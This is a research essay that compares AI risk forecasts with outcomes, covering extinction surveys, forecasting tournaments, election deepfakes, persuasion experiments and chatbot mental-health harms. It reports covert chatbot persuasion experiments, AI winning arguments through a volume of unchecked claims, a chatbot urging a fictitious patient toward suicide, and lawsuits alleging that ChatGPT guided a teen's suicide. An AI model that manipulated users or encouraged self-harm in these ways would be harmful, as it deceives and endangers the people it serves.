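The usual 5% would understate what an informed researcher believes if the low estimates came mainly from researchers who had never heard the arguments for worrying. The AI Impacts survey provides some evidence for this. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues note that existing concern could instead be what leads people to think more about the subject.

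Their paper also contains a much more dramatic comparison, which is best ignored because it conflicts with another table. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. But the other table puts the median answer of what appears to be the same group, on the same question, at 5%. The two figures can't both be right, since if 71% of the answers are above 10%, the median must be too.

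The least worried people in Field's survey also knew least about safety research, but the link was weak. One of the ideas Field asked about was instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Familiarity with this idea had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The survey's few safety researchers, who know these ideas from their work, may have produced much of this correlation. Calculated from Field's averages, the correlation between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated is about −0.4.

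Field also ran a small experiment, which can test cause and effect more directly. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Some got a warning about AI, such as an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and others got a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no clear difference between the texts. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is weak evidence about the effect of years of study.

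*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a different pattern in a March 2026 survey at Harvard. The 89 respondents had come to hear Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Before the talk, those who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates of the risk as those who didn't. Afterwards, 60% of those who had known only a little raised their estimates. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Across the audience, greater familiarity was now associated with lower estimates.

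The audience at this talk wasn't typical (its median answer was around 50% before Soares had spoken), and most of its members weren't AI researchers. But among these people, who were already worried enough to attend, knowing more didn't go with worrying more. The link between knowledge and worry in surveys of researchers such as Field's may therefore come largely from who chooses to study AI safety. If so, teaching the rest of the field about AI safety wouldn't necessarily move the median far from 5%.

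## Forecasts of AI progress that have been scored

It is too early to check AI researchers' predictions about extinction, but we can check many forecasts of how well AI would do on particular tests, because their dates have passed. Most forecasters underestimated AI's performance. This doesn't necessarily mean they understate the risks, because someone can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right about how much harm it will cause.

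### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers argued for four months without persuading each other, Karger and colleagues reported. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote up the main arguments on each side and revised their numbers. Many questions ran to 2050 or 2100, and the organisers wanted to reward careful answers before the outcomes were known. For dates after 2030, they therefore paid participants for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also awarded prizes for persuasive written reasons.

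In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by randomly assigning forecasters to it. Those forecasters were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. But such a test needs questions that can be answered soon, so it can't establish that the method works for forecasts about 2100.

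The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. These were the median estimates for 2100:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The experts' estimate of the risk from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may be about how dangerous the world is in general.

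Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants were also careless. One recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

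### Scoring the answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to four results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
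| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters usually measure errors like these with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. On the MATH result, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.093)², or 0.82, and the experts scored 0.62. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

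The error is squared to reward honest forecasts. If you believe an event has probability q but say p, your expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. A superforecaster who believed 9.3% could expect a penalty of about 0.08 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 50%. The 0.82 penalty was due to bad luck or bad judgement, and we can't tell which from one result.

The four outcomes were not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they are counted as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the four probabilities together, as if the outcomes were independent, would raise that factor to about 65. The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but not by enough to settle much else.

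Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because both groups overestimated climate technology and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So experts in both fields expected more from the technology than superforecasters did, and in AI the higher expectations turned out to be more accurate. That might reflect insight into language models, or people may just expect more of the field they work in.

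Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or another that continued the existing trend. Those rules did well because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't clearly beat the rule that continued the trend.

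### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

Forecasters in 2022 had at least the excuse that they hadn't seen ChatGPT. People who had seen it did better, if they were following AI closely. The 421 mostly junior AI professionals whose forecasts Epoch AI reviewed gave these medians for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
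| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. The forecast for a hacking test had the largest error. Some respondents had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores on it because these would invite scrutiny, and others had not extended the trend.

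The group made a similar mistake about OpenAI's own risk ratings. It gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and the company did. Although the forecasters were unusually worried about AI, they underestimated two of the abilities that bear most directly on large-scale harm. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's top problem by the end of the year, forecasting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

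The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys a broader group of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It weights the public's answers to match the US population. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, uses to track progress. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model completes 80% of the time.

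When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had expected a gain of 1.9 hours over eight months, and 1.6 hours of that gain came less than three weeks after the survey opened.

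The panel's forecasts for the more distant future remain cautious. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100, and, if so, expected it in 2050. Someone who held both views would give about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Superforecasters expected AGI in 2047 and the public in 2037. Superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts in 2022, but they now expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts' date.

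The largest errors were in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including Benjamin Todd's own. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours. When he joined LEAP in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's respondents had correctly forecast the 2025 score months earlier, so the progress up to that point was foreseeable.

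In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set with a million-dollar reward for each, though formal validation could take several years. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem like these. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier penalty of 0.86 if the solution holds. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who had predicted it, and Gary Marcus had called that prediction "pure fantasy".

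Todd blames two mistakes for forecasting slower progress than occurred. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether this would last and often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also expected scores to rise by equal steps, but on a hard test, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, which Todd counts as correct. Todd's forecast for AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

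### Where company leaders were too optimistic

Most of the people who expected too much progress were heads of AI companies, and Todd thinks they overshot only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it generally took six to 18 months.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* revisited the claim after seven months and concluded that it wasn't true even on the most generous reading, as a claim about Anthropic alone. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists more misses. Elon Musk had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Hinton, who runs no AI company, had wrongly expected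 AI to make radiologists obsolete. Of the five predictions the site had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, and presumably counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss, so its one-in-five success rate is a poor guide to how far off these people usually are.

In January 2025 Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, which allowed just under three years. Tripling that to correct for the overshoot, as the slow end of Todd's range suggests, gives the end of 2033 at the latest, still 16 years before the median expert's date for AGI. Todd's range comes from short predictions and may not apply to one this long. Still, people who put powerful AI decades away because they have heard that company leaders exaggerate are correcting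 for much more exaggeration than the leaders' record shows.

### Does faster progress mean greater risk?

The tournament's most accurate forecasters were neither the most nor the least worried about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. If people who underestimated AI also tended to understate its dangers, the most accurate forecasters should have been the most worried.

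The test was too weak to show that forecasting skill is unrelated to having the right view of extinction. A participant could do well on the 38 questions by being right about subjects other than AI, such as hydrogen. The people most and least concerned about AI also gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions in the tournament, so scoring those answers could do little to show which group was the more accurate.

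Participants with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's answers, gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may be weaker evidence for the low estimates than it appears, because the superforecasters' advantage at this task came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have done better because they already knew how other members think.

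A more useful approach is to split a risk estimate into the chance that AI reaches some dangerous level of ability by a given date and the chance of disaster if it does. Suppose one person puts these at 10% and 2%, for a risk of 0.2%. If AI then reaches that level, their estimate should rise tenfold, to 2%. Someone who had said 90% and 2% would start at 1.8% and also rise to 2%, a much smaller change. The more a forecaster's low estimate depended on AI progress being slow, the more they should raise it when progress is faster than they expected.

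Some superforecasters clearly thought extinction from AI unlikely because they doubted that AI would progress quickly. One of them recalled that many others in the tournament saw the recent advances as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Anyone who thought extinction unlikely for that reason should now think it more likely, or at least expect the danger sooner. Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare, which can make a disaster more likely.

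The superforecasters also had reasons besides slow progress for thinking extinction unlikely. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median 1% chance of extinction by 2100, up from the 0.225% they had given for extinction by AI. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. These increases may partly reflect a change in the question, which now covered extinction from any cause. In the main tournament, the two groups had already put that risk at 1% and 6%. Either way, the superforecasters' median was one-sixth of the experts' even when both groups assumed AGI.

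The teams disagreed then about how AI could kill everyone. Some argued that it would be extremely hard to reach millions of people in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort. They also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Others replied that handing over control would be too efficient to resist. We can't settle these disagreements by looking at an AI's high score on a mathematics test.

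METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found the same split in a small pilot. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%, so evidence about AI's abilities could remove most of their disagreement.

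The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about what would happen to society. METR also asked them about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume much faster AI progress, but they remained far apart even when assuming a tenfold acceleration. With only 18 participants, the exact numbers are unreliable, and a doubling of energy use wouldn't necessarily be a disaster. Still, the results make it doubtful that watching AI improve will be enough to make the two groups agree about risk.

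Whether an AI system's abilities lead to actual harm depends on the people who use it and the people trying to stop them. OpenAI's "high" rating, for instance, concerns whether a model could meaningfully help a person with basic training create a biological or similar threat, not whether anyone has tried. Hacking ability is useful both to criminals and to the engineers who repair software, so the unexpectedly high Cybench scores mean that both attacks and a means of defence came sooner than expected. Which side gains more depends on how fast companies fix the flaws their models find.

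Adoption has been quicker than expected on some measures. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%, and revenue also grew faster than expected. This makes harms that depend on wide use more likely to come early, but it doesn't make every harm larger. Upheaval can also come years after heavy use, and AI has had no big effect on economic growth so far.

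Faster progress brings the benefits of AI sooner too, but those benefits reduce the risk only where they strengthen the defences. They also affect how people feel about rapid progress, and LEAP's results show that those feelings are only loosely related to what people expect AI to be able to do.

In the panel's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from 2025 about how AI's impact by 2040 would rank among the great technologies. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters were the most hopeful, with 69.8% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The two groups that expected more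 from AI were, on the whole, less gloomy than the public, though members of the public might well become more worried if they learned that AI is advancing faster than they think.

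## Election deepfakes: a warning that ran ahead of the harm

At the start of a busy election year, the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk to the world over the next two years. It expected more than 3 billion people to vote in 2024 and 2025, and suggested that false information could lead to civil unrest and censorship. IISD's *Misinformation, polarization among top short-term risks* reports that the ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts in academia, business, government and civil society, who put extreme weather second. Misinformation had never appeared on the list before, according to Commercial Risk's *AI-driven disinformation tops WEF's global risk list as elections loom*.

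Many people thought AI would make election disinformation much worse. They expected the US presidential race to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Experts warned of fabricated evidence of fraud and a flood of deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos of things that never happened. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers were more concerned about false information than about any other scenario.

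We can't score the Forum's ranking as a forecast, because the experts were rating severity and the category included lies of every kind. An expert who chose misinformation because of what politicians say on television could feel vindicated by 2024 even without any deepfakes. But we can check the narrower warning that AI fakes would disrupt that year's elections or change their results.

### What people counted afterwards

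The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was sceptical early on of warnings about election deepfakes. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* reports that by May 2024 the institute's researchers had found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections. The share among elections already held was probably higher, since some of the 112 hadn't taken place yet.

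The institute then looked for viral AI-made falsehoods. It confirmed 16 cases during the British general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to Europarabct. It found far more in the US campaign but still called the volume "relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. In January 2025, Stockwell told Parliament in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that there was no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any result in 2024.

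These totals depend heavily on the method. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, worked from 482 news articles and found 14 AI cases in France alone, more than the Turing Institute had found in the French and European elections together. Both counts are small for elections with tens of millions of voters.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could see much more of what people posted. Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Meta also removed about 20 covert influence operations and found that AI had made them only slightly more productive. The company has an interest in saying its platforms coped well, and its figure leaves out posts that no fact-checker rated. Some operations had also moved to platforms with fewer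 safeguards. Fake videos about the US election, which American intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a worldwide database kept by WIRED magazine. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate in California, for example, had laryngitis and openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They acknowledge that the database may be missing many cases. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which covered a slightly longer period, had 133.

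### Why the fakes did so little

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people who fear AI misinformation usually focus too much on its supply. AI can make false stories almost free to produce, but it doesn't give people more time to read them or make them more willing to believe them. People look for claims that fit what they already think, and committed partisans had plenty of those before AI. The Turing Institute's findings fit this account, since people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which the parties are about equally good at reaching voters, so it is less reassuring about other elections.

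People could also deceive voters without AI. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or actors, as AI fakes in the US election. Somebody slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her speech sound slurred. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

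The most notorious American deepfake was a phone message in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A street magician made it in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, but a human impersonator could have recorded much the same thing. AI also didn't drive the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about people eating pets and about hurricane relief.

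Voters are hard to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) notes that even professional campaign advertisements have only small effects on what people think of a candidate.

The warnings may have prevented some of the harm. Dozens of technology companies signed an agreement in February 2024 to fight deceptive election content, and Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the main US candidates in the month before the vote. American regulators imposed a $6 million fine over the Biden call, and nobody repeated it on that scale. But anyone whose request was refused could still get a cheap fake elsewhere, so the refusals can't have made much difference to how many voters were deceived.

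*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a less comforting explanation. It reports that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote candidates rather than attack them, because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If so, 2024 was quiet partly because of restraint, which could disappear once campaigns decided they could get away with more.

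### What a count of viral fakes leaves out

The 2024 counts are best read as minimums, because researchers can count only the fakes they can see. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, points out that false stories also spread through WhatsApp and Telegram, where outsiders can't easily follow them, and that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 US election became clear only years later. This gives less reason to think that hidden fakes changed results, since a fake in a private group would be no more persuasive than a public one unless people trusted the sender more. They may, but the counts don't measure that.

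The evidence that deepfakes were used for harassment is much stronger than the evidence that they deceived voters. During the 2024 campaign, people made pornographic deepfakes of women in British politics, and several of the victims said they were distressed or sickened. Stockwell fears that more cases like these could put women off standing for office. Such deepfakes can harm their victims without going viral or changing any votes. The public warnings, which were mostly about deceived voters, therefore overstated that harm and gave too little attention to harassment.

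The evidence on trust is thinner. The Turing Institute found voters who couldn't tell whether election material was real, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that deepfakes give politicians a "liar's dividend", which lets them dismiss embarrassing but genuine recordings as AI-generated. Neither finding measures how much trust fell or how much of the fall was due to AI. The warnings themselves may also have reduced trust. One British candidate received abuse online after people decided from an edited profile picture that he didn't exist. Stockwell attributes this sort of conspiracy theory partly to exaggerated talk about AI.

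### The midterms of 2026

Two years later American campaigns had lost much of their restraint. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, found in early October that many of the ads didn't disclose their use of AI. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project had found more than 220 AI-generated ads by the middle of the month. There were still no federal rules on using AI in politics, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

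Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). They therefore spent about $62,000 at most in 2024. Because campaigns had barely tried AI advertising by then, the fact that there was little visible harm that year was weak evidence of what would happen if they used it more.

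Even at this scale, the ads apparently didn't decide the midterms. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of them, and the party lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes, won the Texas Senate race. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) and *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (CNA, 2026) came to the same conclusion, although CNA's experts thought the ads might have deepened divisions and eroded trust.

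This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but almost no evidence against a small one. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. If the ads had gained them half a percentage point everywhere, they would still have lost most of the races they lost, and the national result would look much the same. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) says that fundamental questions about how well AI works in elections remain open. There is also no equivalent of Meta's 1% figure. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms, but *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the tracker doesn't establish how many of the claims were made with AI.

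Influence campaigns have become more convincing. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 articles under their names. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a Clemson University researcher who said legitimate outlets had published some of the work because it read as authentic. Most of the covert networks Meta removed in 2024 had struggled to find a real audience. Getting into established publications is one way around that problem, though it doesn't show that readers changed their minds.

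### Chatbots that argue back

There is much better evidence that chatbots can persuade voters than that deepfakes can. Unlike a deepfake, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that chatbots changed people's views more than standard campaign ads did, in experiments with 19,145 participants. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes an earlier experiment in which a chat of about six minutes moved support for a US presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

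*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political subject. Among the human persuaders, debaters, canvassers and the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament competed for a top prize of £1,000, while randomly chosen members of the public could win only £10. The debaters had also chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research.

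| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI also raised more money than the canvassers for a charity that the canvassers' firm had once collected for. Each participant could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

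AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims mattered more than whether they were true, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

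When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters less for conversations in the last week of a campaign, because their effect would have little time to fade before the vote.

These participants had agreed to hear an argument in exchange for pay. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, recruited 3,160 registered voters in three states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single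 conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, although a more precise three-question measure showed a tiny effect. Given the margin of error, the 1-point effect could be anywhere from about −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the experiment can't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close election.

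Covert persuasion failed largely because the chatbot had so few chances to raise the argument. Four in ten participants never saw it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. Those who did usually got a passing remark, which changed their views far less than the open conversation changed the views of others. They also rated the chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. A company could give bolder instructions or train a model specifically to persuade, but users and auditors would detect that more easily.

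The two experiments are compatible, because the effect on an election depends on both how many voters have a persuasive conversation and how much it sways them. If an open conversation moves 21 people in 100 but only one voter in 20 has one, the overall shift is about 1 point. In late September 2026, elections came up in only about 0.5% of US conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. The share of voters involved could be much larger, since someone who talked to a chatbot 200 times during a campaign would, on average, have one conversation that touched on elections. But the people who raise politics are probably the hardest to persuade.

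The 2024 warning was therefore wrong about the mechanism and the date. Deepfakes were rarer than people feared and did little that simpler tricks couldn't, and they don't seem to have decided the midterms even though campaigns spent heavily on making them. People who expected deepfakes to swing national elections overstated that risk. Those people may still be right about AI's wider power over elections, because the main reasons deepfakes failed don't all apply to chatbots. A simpler fake can replace a deepfake, but without chatbots no campaign could afford to give millions of voters a 14-minute argument with someone better than a champion debater. It is still unknown whether voters would agree to have that argument, so it is too early to say whether people overstate or understate this risk.

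## Chatbots and mental health: a harm that few put high on the list

Few people who drew up lists of AI risks put harmful attachment to chatbots near the top, though people had described the problem since the 1960s. By October 2026, nine American states were suing OpenAI over it and related harms. Election deepfakes, by contrast, drew loud warnings but did little visible harm.

### Who saw it coming

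In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* quotes his conclusion that a very short exposure to the program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He presumably meant that people imagined the program understood them, not that they became mentally ill, so he deserves more credit for foreseeing attachment to chatbots than psychosis.

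Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) set out 21 risks of language models in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a paper for Google's AI company DeepMind. One risk was that people would treat a chatbot as human and rely on it too much. Their example was an invented user who feels anxious and sad and wants therapy or a friend, and a chatbot that claims to be a qualified therapist. They also suggested that chatbots might encourage excessive use and lower people's well-being, as some researchers feared video recommendations did. The states made a similar allegation five years later.

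But Weidinger and colleagues didn't rank their 21 risks, and they marked this one as "anticipated", meaning that nobody had yet established whether it was a significant concern. They spelled out only a mild psychological harm, disappointment with a chatbot that wasn't up to the job. They treated a much more serious example as a case of bad medical information, a separate risk that they marked as "observed". When doctors tested a medical chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3, it encouraged a fictitious patient to end their life.

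Later lists gave the problem little prominence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has four headings: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. A list of possible catastrophes has no particular reason to include loneliness. The scenarios that Grace and colleagues put to AI researchers that year are better evidence, because they covered many kinds of risk. After false information, the scenarios that the most researchers thought deserved serious concern were manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making powerful tools, authoritarian control and economic inequality. None of these is about mental health.

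*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warned that people who replaced human company with AI might end up unfulfilled in "epidemic proportions", but called such risks hypothetical. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combined 74 lists of AI risks into one database. Emotional dependence has no category of its own there and comes under "overreliance and unsafe use", together with risks such as trusting AI in a medical emergency. In late 2025, the Delphi specialists still put overreliance near the bottom for expected severity, although at least one bereaved family had already blamed a chatbot for a death.

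The most specific early warning about mental illness came from the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. He tried ChatGPT soon after its release and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. In 2023 he proposed that realistic conversations with a machine few people understand could make delusions worse in people prone to them. The public also judged this risk better than the AI experts Pew surveyed, who were much less worried about the loss of human connection.

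Several people predicted this harm in some detail, but those who decided which AI risks were most urgent mostly chose others.

### The lawsuits

The first lawsuits over deaths came from the families of young users. One family alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to take his own life, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts.

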